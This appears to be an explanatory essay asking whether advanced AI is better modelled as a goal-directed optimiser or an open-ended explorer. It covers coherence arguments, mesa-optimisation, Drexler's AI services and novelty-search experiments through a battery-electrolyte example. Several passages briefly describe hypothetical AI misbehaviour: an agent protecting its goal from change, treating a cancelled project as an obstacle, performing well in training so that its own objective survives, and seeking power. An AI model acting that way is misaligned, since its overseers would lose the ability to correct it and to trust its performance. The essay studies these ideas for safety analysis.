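# Is advanced AI better modelled as a goal-directed optimiser or as an open-ended explorer?

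## What do "optimiser" and "explorer" mean here?

Most people who write about the future of artificial intelligence picture an advanced AI as a machine with a goal. The machine ranks its options by some fixed quantity or outcome, its objective, and takes the highest-ranked one. People in a smaller tradition, which grew out of attempts to reproduce evolution in computers, picture powerful intelligence as a process that keeps producing new things without a particular goal.

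A system is an optimiser if the best way to predict its behaviour is to assume that it chooses actions by how well they serve a fixed objective. It is an explorer if the best way is to assume that it seeks what is new or learnable, with no fixed end state. Much of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe starts from an optimiser that has a goal, is competent enough to reach it, and has no concern for anything the goal leaves out. Someone who expects explorers has to rework that argument and may end up worrying about other things.

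Some vocabulary first. Today's AI systems are mostly models, very large mathematical functions full of adjustable numbers, and training is the procedure that adjusts the numbers. In reinforcement learning, one common form of training, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the procedure shifts the numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. That score is the reward. It acts on the model from outside, and nothing guarantees that the trained model ends up wanting reward, or wanting anything. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them; an objective that the agent itself holds is its goal. Search means generating candidates and deciding which to keep. (Training is a search too, through possible settings of the numbers.)

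Suppose a battery company asks an AI for a better electrolyte, the substance (usually a liquid) that carries ions between a battery's two electrodes. Each candidate is a recipe that specifies a salt, a solvent and a trace additive, and how much of each to use. The company might choose as its objective the number of times a test cell can charge and discharge before it loses a fifth of its capacity.

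### The machine with a goal

The best-known definition behind the optimiser picture comes from the AI theorists Legg and Hutter, who wrote in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They reached it by working through other people's definitions, more than seventy by the count in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). Nearly all of these describe an individual who deals with its surroundings and in some sense succeeds, and they reasoned that success implies an objective. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they had gone a little further and argued that without an objective, an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences.

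Legg and Hutter make this precise using the set-up of reinforcement learning. The agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. That goal never changes in a narrow sense, but it is flexible in a broader sense because the environment determines what earns the reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins, and the player keeps them after correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If they are heavily biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess, still aiming to win as many coins as possible.

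The formal measure adds up performance over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1 by definition. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains.

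Legg and Hutter do not specify how the agent π works inside, so it could be a person pushing buttons. Υ therefore measures how well behaviour serves an objective supplied by the tester. A high score does not show that the agent has an objective of its own, much less that it would keep one outside the test.

In *Optimization* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, instead treats an optimiser as something that steers the world towards outcomes it ranks highly. He proposes measuring this by dividing the number of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved by the number of all possible outcomes, and expressing the result in bits. If the company's AI delivers a recipe, and only ten in ten million recipes would last at least as long, it has hit a one-in-a-million target, worth about 20 bits. For Yudkowsky, intelligence is doing this efficiently,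 with little time and material.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives a reason to expect the goal to stay fixed. It treats intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which could serve almost any final goal. An agent whose goal concerns the future is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it later, so it has a reason to prevent the goal from changing. The argument applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent revises its subgoals all the time. Bostrom also lists exceptions in which an agent would change a final goal. For instance, it might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make a deal.

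### The process without a finish

The explorer picture began in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in software. The field's classic system is Tierra, from 1991, in which small self-copying programs share one computer's memory. The experimenter wrote the first program and then let evolution run. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites, though nobody had specified either as a target.

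*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) calls this open-ended search and contrasts it with the directed search of ordinary machine learning. In directed search, an engineer writes a formal objective that reflects the desired result and adjusts the model until it scores well. In open-ended search, the experimenter sets up conditions that seem likely to produce variety and hopes that something valuable appears among the many results. The incentive that drives open-ended search, which the paper compares to the rules of an economy, is a guess about what makes a system creative.

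Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley were among those who brought open-ended search into mainstream AI. *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) took it beyond artificial-life worlds and applied it to mazes and walking robots, using novelty search, which keeps candidates that differ from earlier ones. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they also drew on history, pointing out that natural evolution has no final objective and that no single fixed goal unites technology, mathematics and art. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) proposed open-endedness as a grand challenge and suggested that it could be both a way of discovering intelligence and a component of AI itself.

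Those are two separate suggestions, and the historical examples are relevant mainly to the discovery of intelligence. Evolution and mathematics are processes that operate through enormous numbers of individuals. Such a process has no final goal, but that doesn't tell us what goals the individuals have.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel explicitly contrasted the two views in *Superintelligence* (2015), a long review of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He objected that they treat intelligent systems as "reward-maximizers" and preferred the account in Weinbaum and Veitas's *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), which treats intelligence as self-organisation and continuing development.

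### One request, two systems

The battery company's request looks quite different in the hands of each system.

| | The AI as an optimiser | The AI as an explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the goal come from? | The company's request, or whatever training put in its place | Each new aim comes out of the last findings; nobody names a final one |
| Does it stay fixed? | Yes. Methods and subgoals change, the count of charge cycles does not | No. An odd result with one salt can turn the work towards that salt, and later away from batteries |
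| What counts as success? | A cell that lasts more cycles | A result that differs from earlier ones or teaches something, whatever the cell does |
| When does it stop? | When it reaches a set target or can find nothing better | It has no finish line, though it may run out of new things or of money |

Either system could disappoint the company. The optimiser might return a recipe for a battery that lasts twice as long as the old one but gives off a poisonous gas when it overheats, because the cycle count didn't measure gas. The explorer might return four hundred recipes, including one for a promising heat-storage material, but none for a better battery.

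The optimiser and the explorer differ less clearly on stopping than the table suggests. An optimiser instructed to get "as many cycles as possible" has no natural stopping point either, since an untried recipe may always be better. But we can say in advance what would improve the optimiser's situation, whereas for the explorer we can say this only in general terms, because what counts as new depends on what it has already found.

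### Process, model or whole system?

The answer to "Is this AI an optimiser?" can depend on whether the question is about the training process, the trained model, or the wider system, which includes the model, its tools, its memory and any search loop around it.

Biological evolution is the standard case. Natural selection retains the variants that happen to leave more descendants. It has no foresight or plan, yet it produced human beings, who plan decades ahead, often for things other than having descendants. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what the designer of a search hopes for, the incentive that drives the search, and the incentives that the resulting agents acquire. In evolution, the incentive driving the search is to survive and reproduce. People acquired hunger and sexual desire, which served reproduction well enough in the ancestral environment. Today birth control lets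 people have sex without reproducing, and in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does.

The label is disputed even when it is applied only to the process. Yudkowsky counts natural selection as an optimisation process, though a slow and wasteful one, while Lehman and Stanley treat it as the model of a search with no final objective. Specifying a timescale removes much of the disagreement. The prediction that variants leaving more offspring will spread is useful over a few generations, but it gives almost no idea of what will be alive in a billion years. Yudkowsky himself notes that the optimiser description fails when one gene variant can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, because a population cycling through those variants is not moving towards any endpoint.

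The parts of the electrolyte AI can differ in the same way. Suppose its developer trained it with rewards for correct chemistry answers, so training pushed steadily towards one objective. The trained model may still have no aim that outlasts a single conversation. The company then puts the model in a loop that saves every recipe and prompts it for one unlike any saved so far. The wider system now explores, although the model inside it only answers each request as well as it can. If an engineer changes the loop to keep only the best recipe so far and prompt for an improvement, the same model becomes part of an optimiser.

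A fact about one level is weak evidence about the next. For example, we can't be sure what a model pursues just from what it was rewarded for in training, and a model can be part of an inventive search loop without being curious itself.

### What "better modelled" means

Calling something an optimiser is partly a claim about how to predict it. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining a system (summarised in *Would the Trees Dim the Lights?*, 2023). From the physical stance, we predict what a system will do from its physical structure, and from the design stance, we predict it from how the system was built to work. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predict that it will act on them, without needing to know its structure or design. Yudkowsky gives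 the example of IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, whose victory an opponent could predict far more easily than its moves.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes three of its examples from Dennett. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path better than a supposed wish to reach the ground, because the wish does not explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A goal is the better description for a game-playing program such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays Go. The network that picks its moves is a vast list of apparently arbitrary numbers, and "it wants to win" is a very short description of what they do.

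They then turn the comparison into a calculation. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" description names an objective and assumes that the system mostly acts to serve it. Each family of descriptions gives the observed behaviour some probability, M. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule yields

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)).

The test bed is a small grid on which a triangle moves among four coloured balloons. The triangle can be modelled as an agent with one of four goals, one for each balloon, or as a device that follows a table. The table gives a move for each of 24 combinations of the device's last step and the cell ahead, and there are more than a hundred trillion possible tables. Some of the triangle's paths were better described by a goal and others by a table.

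The economist Robin Hanson worried in a comment on *Optimization* that any behaviour would count as optimising something unless one narrows down the possible preferences. Yudkowsky replied that a guess about a system's preferences has to predict outcomes in advance, or at least make some more surprising than others. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he added that there must be no better description that leaves out optimising, which rules out a coin that always lands heads.

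The label "explorer" must meet the same standard. Behaviour in familiar situations often won't show which description fits better, because an optimiser also explores when exploring increases its reward. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a reward of 0.9 per round with one that experiments for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the experimenter has 36 and the other agent about 90, but after 1,000 the experimenter leads by 936 to about 900. An observer who saw only the first 80 rounds might well have taken the experimenter for an explorer.

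New situations are better tests of the two descriptions. Suppose a new instrument at the battery laboratory shows that one hopeless recipe forms a solid that no chemist has described. Someone who models the AI as an optimiser for charge cycles should expect it to move on, unless the solid offers some clue to a longer-lasting cell, while someone who models it as an explorer should expect it to drop what it is doing and make more of the solid. Whichever description better predicts the AI's behaviour over many such surprises is the better model of that system, at that level and in that range of conditions.

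Researchers dispute how much this settles. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) reads Dennett as saying, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only facts about how well that description fits. It also notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) is more sceptical. Its mathematics generally allows many ways of interpreting the same system as an agent, which casts doubt on whether agents can be separated from non-agents even in principle. A system may also fit neither the optimiser nor the explorer description. An AI that merely reacts to each request, as the table-following triangle reacts to the cell ahead, is a device in Orseau's sense, and attributing a goal or a preference for novelty to it would not improve predictions of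 its behaviour.

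## Why expect an advanced AI to act as an optimiser?

Many researchers expect AI systems to behave more like optimisers as they become more capable. Some argue that a capable agent will have consistent preferences, because inconsistent ones would lead it to waste resources. Others base their case on how developers train AI, what customers will pay for, or what long and difficult tasks require.

These arguments could support either of two conclusions. One is that an advanced AI will pursue whatever task it is assigned. If the electrolyte AI were like this, it would work hard on the battery and drop the project as soon as the company cancelled it. The other is that an advanced AI will have a lasting goal of its own, which it carries from one job to the next. For that AI, a cancelled project could be an obstacle. Bostrom's point that an agent has a reason to protect its goal from change is much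 more worrying if the goal is lasting.

### Inconsistent preferences cost money

The standard account of consistent choice is expected utility theory. It gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and weights that number by the outcome's probability. Suppose that utility is simply the number of charge cycles. A recipe that is certain to last 1,000 cycles scores 1,000. A recipe with an even chance of lasting 3,000 cycles or none scores 1,500, so the agent picks the gamble. In general, if u(o) is the utility of outcome o and p_X(o) is its probability under option X, the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

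Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o)

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that a machine whose decisions are coherent will choose as if it were maximising a consistent utility function. The usual defence of this claim is the money pump, a series of trades that steadily takes money from an agent whose preferences conflict.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example set in 1955. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). He prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. He prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C) for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. The dean charges $20 for each swap.

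| Swap | Contract he now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | $0 |
| A for C | C | $20 |
| C for B | B | $40 |
| B for A | A | $60 |

The candidate is back where he started, $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again.

A candidate who knew about all the offers in advance could avoid this. He would see that trading on from C leads back to A with less money, so he would stop at C. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. With these three contracts, the dean first offers to let the candidate keep A for $20 and end the matter. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer him B for free, and if he refuses that too, C for free. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take C over A, so at the second he would take B over C. Refusing to pay now would therefore leave him with B. He prefers A to B even at a cost of $20, so he pays. His foresight leads him to pay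 for A, although he could have kept it for nothing by turning down all three offers.

Someone with circular preferences can lose money even if nobody is trying to exploit them. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and wastes a lot of money on taxis. An AI with preferences like these would waste money, time or computing power. Its developers would want to fix that, and a sufficiently capable AI might fix it by itself. According to this argument, advanced AI will therefore behave as if it maximises expected utility.

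The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this conclusion, taken alone, rules out no behaviour. For example, a robot that twitches at random perfectly maximises a utility function that awards one point for each twitch it actually makes and zero for anything else, though nobody would say the robot has a goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* makes the point more generally: expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if it applies to whole histories of actions. This is the same worry Hanson raised about optimisation, and it has the same remedy, which is to restrict what the utility function may be about.

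Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah with the more modest claim that the argument matters if it makes goal-directed behaviour more likely, even if it rules nothing out. This might happen in training. A purchasing AI that pays three fees to get back to its first contract will score worse than one that keeps the money, so training will tend to weaken that habit.

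That seems right to me as far as results go, but the conclusion now rests on how developers train the AI.

If developers grade how a system acts as well as what it achieves, training could produce something other than an optimiser. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues this for systems with constraints that no benefit can outweigh. A coherence argument against such constraints assumes that the training reward depends only on the value of outcomes, but a developer who wants the constraints can choose a different reward.

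Even for an agent that cares only about results, the mathematics proves less than people often claim. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, went through the theorems that writers on AI safety cite and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk a needless loss. The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by which an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions:

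- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of some third option dilutes both.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

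The theorem is not about losing money. The Complete Class Theorem does concern strategies that another strategy beats, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Thornley focuses on completeness. You might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If you still have no preference with the dollar added, you have what he calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

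A trader can try to exploit the gap. You trade the egg and a dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone. You have lost a dollar without making a trade you disliked, but your preferences only allowed those trades and didn't require them. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy you keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar you gave up. He shows that an agent following this policy is safe from every money pump that exploits incomplete preferences. The agent also never has to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen has since turned the idea into a formal choice rule.

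Gustafsson would not accept this way out, because he assumes that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get, whereas Thornley's policy also depends on what the agent has turned down. Gustafsson defends his assumption as a matter of rationality, but a forecast about AI concerns what a system will do. Thornley has the better case on that question, because nothing stops an AI from keeping a record of the offers it has refused. This also weakens Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions, since the money pumps he uses for them assume completeness. For continuity, he has only something close to a money pump.

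The philosopher Adam Bales goes further in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*. As Harris summarises the paper, Bales denies that advanced AI will necessarily avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that knowing an AI maximises expected utility would let us predict its behaviour. Bales also argues that maximising may use a lot of resources and bring little benefit. An AI that loses a dollar a year to an obscure inconsistency in its preferences may do better to ignore it than to check millions of preferences against one another.

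Advanced AI might still end up with complete preferences simply because of how its training data is collected. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally collect data on human preferences by asking people to choose between alternatives, without letting them answer that the two are incomparable. A model trained on such data may learn to rank all options because the data never marks any as incomparable.

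Shah's and Thornley's objections severely limit what the coherence argument can show. If an "outcome" can be a whole history of actions, every system maximises expected utility, so the claim that advanced AI will do so is empty. If outcomes are things like money and batteries, the claim has content, but a capable agent can violate it safely. At most, the argument shows how an agent that already cares about results will pursue them. It doesn't show that an AI will care about results, either for the length of a task or permanently.

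### Training may produce a planner

Training might give an AI a goal, even though logic alone does not. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization* when training, which is itself a search, would produce a model that also searches. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. This definition is stricter than saying that a goal predicts the system's behaviour, because it specifies how the system works internally.

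Suppose the developer of the electrolyte AI trains it on thousands of kinds of chemistry problem. The model could store a separate rule for each kind, but the rules would use up much of its capacity and might fail on an unfamiliar salt. Or it could learn one general procedure: propose a recipe, predict the result, compare that with what the problem requires, and try again. This procedure takes less space and also works on new problems. Training that rewards correct answers across many tasks and tends to find compact solutions may therefore produce it.

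Hubinger and colleagues call a model like this a mesa-optimiser, and they stress that its objective may differ from the one used in training. If every good recipe in training happened to be a runny liquid, the model might have learned to look for runny liquids. They also warn that something shaped by optimisation need not itself optimise. An engineer designs a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap does not search for ways to do so. Much of what a model learns could also work without search, because a stored response to a familiar problem takes less time and computation than planning.

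Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) challenges a further inference people often make, from "training rewarded this model" to "this model wants reward". Turner imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations just led it to do so, such as recognising a piece of rubbish and reaching for it. Even if the robot later worked out that the button causes these changes, it would have no particular reason to seize the button, because the presses had strengthened thoughts about rubbish, not about the button. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) had also argued that reinforcement learning systems do not seek their rewards and need not produce agents.

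Turner's argument counts against reward as the model's goal, but it doesn't settle what the model learned instead. The robot may have learned a set of habits, or it may have learned to want a clean room and to plan for one. The argument also doesn't rule out a model that wants reward. If thinking about reward during training helped a model do better, training could strengthen those thoughts too.

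The argument that an AI will learn to plan gives more reason to expect it to pursue assigned tasks than goals of its own. A model that faces thousands of tasks with different aims will do much better if it takes its aim from each request than if it brings its own. Developers also tend to divide training into separate episodes and score each one by itself. A model that spent one episode saving money for later episodes would lose points, so training would weaken the habit.

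A lasting goal could survive training if it never lowered the score. Hubinger and colleagues describe one such case, in which a model performs well during training so that its own objective will survive until training ends. But this gives no reason to think that training would favour a model with a lasting goal over one that simply does the task.

### Customers pay for finished work

A battery company would rather buy a working recipe than advice about each step towards one. An AI that is given a goal and works out how to achieve it saves the company labour, and it may find methods that no chemist would have thought of. Firms that sell such systems should do better than firms that sell passive tools. On this argument, optimisers will come to dominate the market, even though no theorem requires it.

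Drexler accepts that people will demand finished work but expects what he calls comprehensive AI services to meet that demand. Each service performs a limited task, such as translating a document. Because services can also develop new services, the collection could grow to cover nearly every task people want done, at a superhuman level, without a single agent in charge. For the battery, one service might propose molecules, another simulate them, a third design experiments and a fourth look for dangers, while the company's managers decide which candidates to fund.

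Each service could be very good at its job without having preferences about the company's future. Drexler argues that a system built from such parts is not equivalent to one agent that maximises a utility function, even if we can model each part as an agent. He sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI, and he thinks a general-purpose agent offers no compelling value beyond what the services provide. His picture includes agents as one type of product among others. He doesn't claim that such a world would be safe, because the same services could strengthen people with bad intentions or help somebody build a dangerous agent.

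The long-running agents that AI companies sold in 2025 and 2026 are evidence against part of Drexler's picture. Given a written request for a piece of software, for example, such an agent makes a plan, writes the code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours. Customers evidently value a system that carries out a job from beginning to end. And one general model often does work that Drexler would divide among many specialised services.

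The jobs themselves look more like his services. A customer sets the goal, the agent stops when it has delivered the work or used up its budget, and the same underlying model works for thousands of other customers with unrelated goals. During a job, we may be able to predict the agent's next move very well by assuming it is trying to get the program to work. But that goal may belong to the wider system and not to the model. Sales figures don't show whether the model would pursue anything once the job was over. Finding that out requires experiments on the models.

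An assigned task becomes harder to distinguish from a lasting goal as the job gets longer. An AI asked to run a company's battery division for five years has to keep its aim through changes of staff, budget and technology, and for most purposes that is a lasting goal. But if the company leaves the battery business, it will want the AI to drop that aim. Customers therefore have reason to pay for an AI that persists against obstacles but gives up its aim when they tell it to. The economic argument supports expecting AIs to pursue assigned tasks, possibly very long ones, but sellers have a motive to avoid giving them goals that the customer can't change.

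### Long tasks need an end in view

Another argument does not depend on commercial incentives. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and an AI gets each step right 99% of the time. If one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, the AI will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99 to the power of 1,000). To do better, it has to recognise and repair its mistakes, which requires some standard of what the work is for.

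Surprises have a similar effect. On the way from a promising battery recipe to a working factory, a supplier may go bankrupt or a seal may leak. Nobody can write down the right response to every such event in advance, so an AI that copes with them all must somehow work out which available actions still lead to a working factory. As with Deep Blue, we could predict the outcome more easily than the individual moves. The AI may also find that money and access help with almost any plan. Research on power-seeking, which a later section covers, starts from this idea.

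One objection is that a system can plan towards an end without having that end as a goal. A navigation program searches through many routes for the fastest one to the airport. If the driver decides to go to the beach instead, the program plans a route to the beach and does nothing to keep the airport as the destination. A superhuman planner for factories could work the same way, producing plans for people to carry out.

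The comparison has limits, because the navigation program works on a map it was given and outputs only routes. A planner for factories would have to build its own model of the world, and a good enough model would include the people who can stop the plan. Having people carry out the plan helps less than it seems to if they can't understand it, because they are then just following the machine's instructions. If they can understand it, they may well let the machine carry it out to save time.

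Someone could also divide the work. Drexler argues that even high-level engineering design breaks down into distinct subtasks that don't resemble the work of an agent. A manager or an ordinary computer program could keep the overall plan and assign pieces of it, each with its own standard for what counts as a mistake. Something in the wider system would still steer towards the factory, but no single model would have to. How far this can go is an open question. It works best when the pieces are fairly independent, so that a discovery in one doesn't change what all the others should be doing.

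So a system that succeeds at long and unpredictable tasks probably does, as a whole, act as an optimiser while it is working on them. This is a stronger result than the coherence arguments give, because it concerns behaviour we could observe. It doesn't show that the goal persists after the task ends, or that the model has the goal when the surrounding system does not. It also assumes that the system can recognise progress. A battery developer can count charge cycles at every stage, but on some problems the steps that lead to a solution look nothing like progress at the time.

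## How does a search without a fixed goal work, and when does it succeed?

Suppose a robot stands in a maze with the exit two metres to the north. A wall blocks the direct route, and the only way round it begins to the south. An engineer breeds a controller for the robot by testing a population of slightly different controllers, copying the best ones with small random changes, and repeating. If the engineer scores each controller by how close the robot finishes to the exit, the highest scorers will drive the robot north and press it against the wall. A controller that sends the robot south leaves it farther from the exit, so the engineer's program discards that controller before further changes can produce one that gets round the wall.

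Distance to the exit is a misleading objective here, because the score gets worse along the path to the solution. Lehman and Stanley compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push them together, which looks like getting in deeper. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious the goal, the less useful its score is for deciding which way to go next.

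Someone who understands the finger trap pushes inward at once in order to get out. So a search that judges each step by its immediate score fails when the objective is misleading, but a planner that can foresee where the steps lead can still succeed. The case for searching without a fixed goal depends on how often no person or machine can foresee where the steps lead.

### Keeping whatever is different

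Novelty search ignores the objective when it chooses which candidates to keep. It repeats four steps:

1. Describe what each candidate did in a few numbers. For a maze robot, these can be the coordinates of the place where it finished.
2. Compare this behaviour with the rest of the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours that were unusual in their time.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours.
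4. Breed from the candidates with the highest scores, and add any that pass a set threshold to the archive.

In symbols, the novelty of a behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest behaviour. Take k = 2, an archive of three finishing places at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and an exit at (2,2). One new robot finishes at (1,1). Its two nearest neighbours are each 1 away, so it scores 1. Another finishes at (5,0), which is 4 from (1,0) and 5 from (0,0), so it scores 4.5. The first robot is about 1.4 from the exit and the second about 3.6. A search for the exit would keep the first, and novelty search keeps the second.

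The score doesn't depend on the exit, which the program checks for only to know when to stop. Novelty search can still find the exit because a maze has a limited number of places to finish. Robots that crash into the nearest wall soon score badly, since many others have crashed there before. To finish somewhere new, a robot has to steer round the wall, and sooner or later one of the new places is the exit. Lehman and Stanley describe the same progression for a two-legged robot. Once the population has fallen over in all the easy ways, a robot can do something new only by staying upright.

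### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley's 2011 experiments used a simulated robot with six sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls and four that showed the direction of the exit. A small neural network turned the readings into steering and speed. Every condition used the same breeding program, which starts with very simple networks and gradually adds connections. The conditions differed only in whether a robot's score was its novelty, its closeness to the exit, or a random number. The novelty score used k = 15 and squared distances. A run succeeded if some robot finished within five units of the exit.

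| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to exit | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | — |

On the hard maze, where the route makes a long detour through places that score badly, Lehman and Stanley found that scoring robots by closeness to the exit worked no better than scoring them at random. It succeeded three times, or four according to a later passage of their paper. Novelty search needed about 35,000 robot tests on average when it succeeded. On the medium maze, novelty search and the search for the exit both always succeeded, but they took about 18,000 and 56,000 tests respectively.

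The successful robots typically drove straight through the maze, whichever score was used to select them. Someone who watched only the finished robot would probably predict its movements best by assuming it was trying to reach the exit. An exploring process can therefore produce something that looks very much like an optimiser, as evolution did.

The result has held up in later work. *BR-NS* (2021) repeated the experiment in a misleading maze, and again robots selected for closeness to the goal got stuck in dead ends while novelty search got out easily. But novelty search also succeeds less often as mazes get harder. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it succeeded 48 times on a hard maze, 39 times on a very hard one and 24 times on an extremely hard one, using the best tested value of k for each maze.

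Lehman and Stanley also bred controllers for a simulated two-legged walker. Across 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that covered an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for a search that rewarded distance. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from the distance-based search covered 6.8. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance ended with gaits of fewer than four steps, presumably because toppling forwards gains some ground immediately, while an early attempt at a proper stride ends in a fall.

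These experiments compare novelty with one particular objective, and in the maze that objective was a poor one, because straight-line distance ignores the walls. Distance along the corridors would shrink at every step of the correct route, so a search that followed it should do well. But measuring it requires a map, which is easy to get for a maze. For an unsolved scientific problem, having the equivalent of a map may amount to knowing most of the answer. Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective.

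### Someone has to say what counts as different

Novelty search has no objective, but it still depends on human judgement, because a person has to choose the behaviour description. If the battery company described its electrolytes by colour, novelty search would find recipes for electrolytes of many different colours. Describing them by conductivity and boiling point would give it a better chance of finding something useful. Choosing the description draws on much of the knowledge that an engineer would otherwise put into an objective.

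Novelty search can work with a rough description of behaviour or a detailed one. When Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into just 16 squares and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical, the search took about three times as long but still found the exit. When they described each robot by 200 points along its path, or 400 numbers, the search did about as well as it had with the original description. It did worse when the description treated robots that ended up in very different places as the same. In one test they described each robot only by how far from the exit it finished, so robots in opposite corners of the maze could count as the same, and novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs.

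A bigger problem for novelty search is an environment with too many ways to be different. With two outer walls of the hard maze removed, a robot could wander off into empty space, where every finishing place was new but none helped it learn about mazes. Novelty search found the exit in 5 runs out of 100, compared with 2 for the search that aimed for the exit, which isn't a significant difference. Chemistry seems more like the open maze than the closed one, since a chemist can vary a useless recipe forever. Lehman and Stanley suggest looking for novelty only among candidates that meet a minimum standard. For electrolytes, the standard might be that the liquid conducts ions and doesn't catch fire.

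A search's archive can also be too small. In the hard maze, an archive limited to the last 250 entries worked as well as an unlimited one. But *BR-NS* shows that in spaces with more dimensions, a search with too small an archive can repeatedly rediscover behaviours that the archive no longer holds.

### The best of every kind

Novelty search does not reward improving what it finds. Once a robot has reached a corner of the maze, a faster route to the same corner is not rewarded. Quality diversity methods add competition, but only between similar candidates. An early one, novelty search with local competition, rewards a candidate both for being unusual and for outperforming its nearest neighbours, as *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) explains.

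*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, the simplest such method to describe. Suppose the battery company cares about how runny an electrolyte is and how much it costs. It divides each property into ten bands, which gives a grid of 100 cells. The program picks a recipe already in the grid, changes it slightly, tests the result and finds the cell where it belongs. The program puts the new recipe in that cell if the cell is empty or if the new recipe survives more charge cycles than the one already there.

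A thick, cheap recipe that lasts 300 cycles can therefore stay in the grid alongside a runny, expensive one that lasts 2,000, as long as it is the best thick, cheap recipe so far. A search for cycles alone would soon drop it. In MAP-Elites, its descendants may move into other cells and eventually displace the recipes there. The company also ends up with the best recipe found for each combination of thickness and cost. If the price of one solvent triples, it can restart the search from the best recipe in a cheaper part of the grid.

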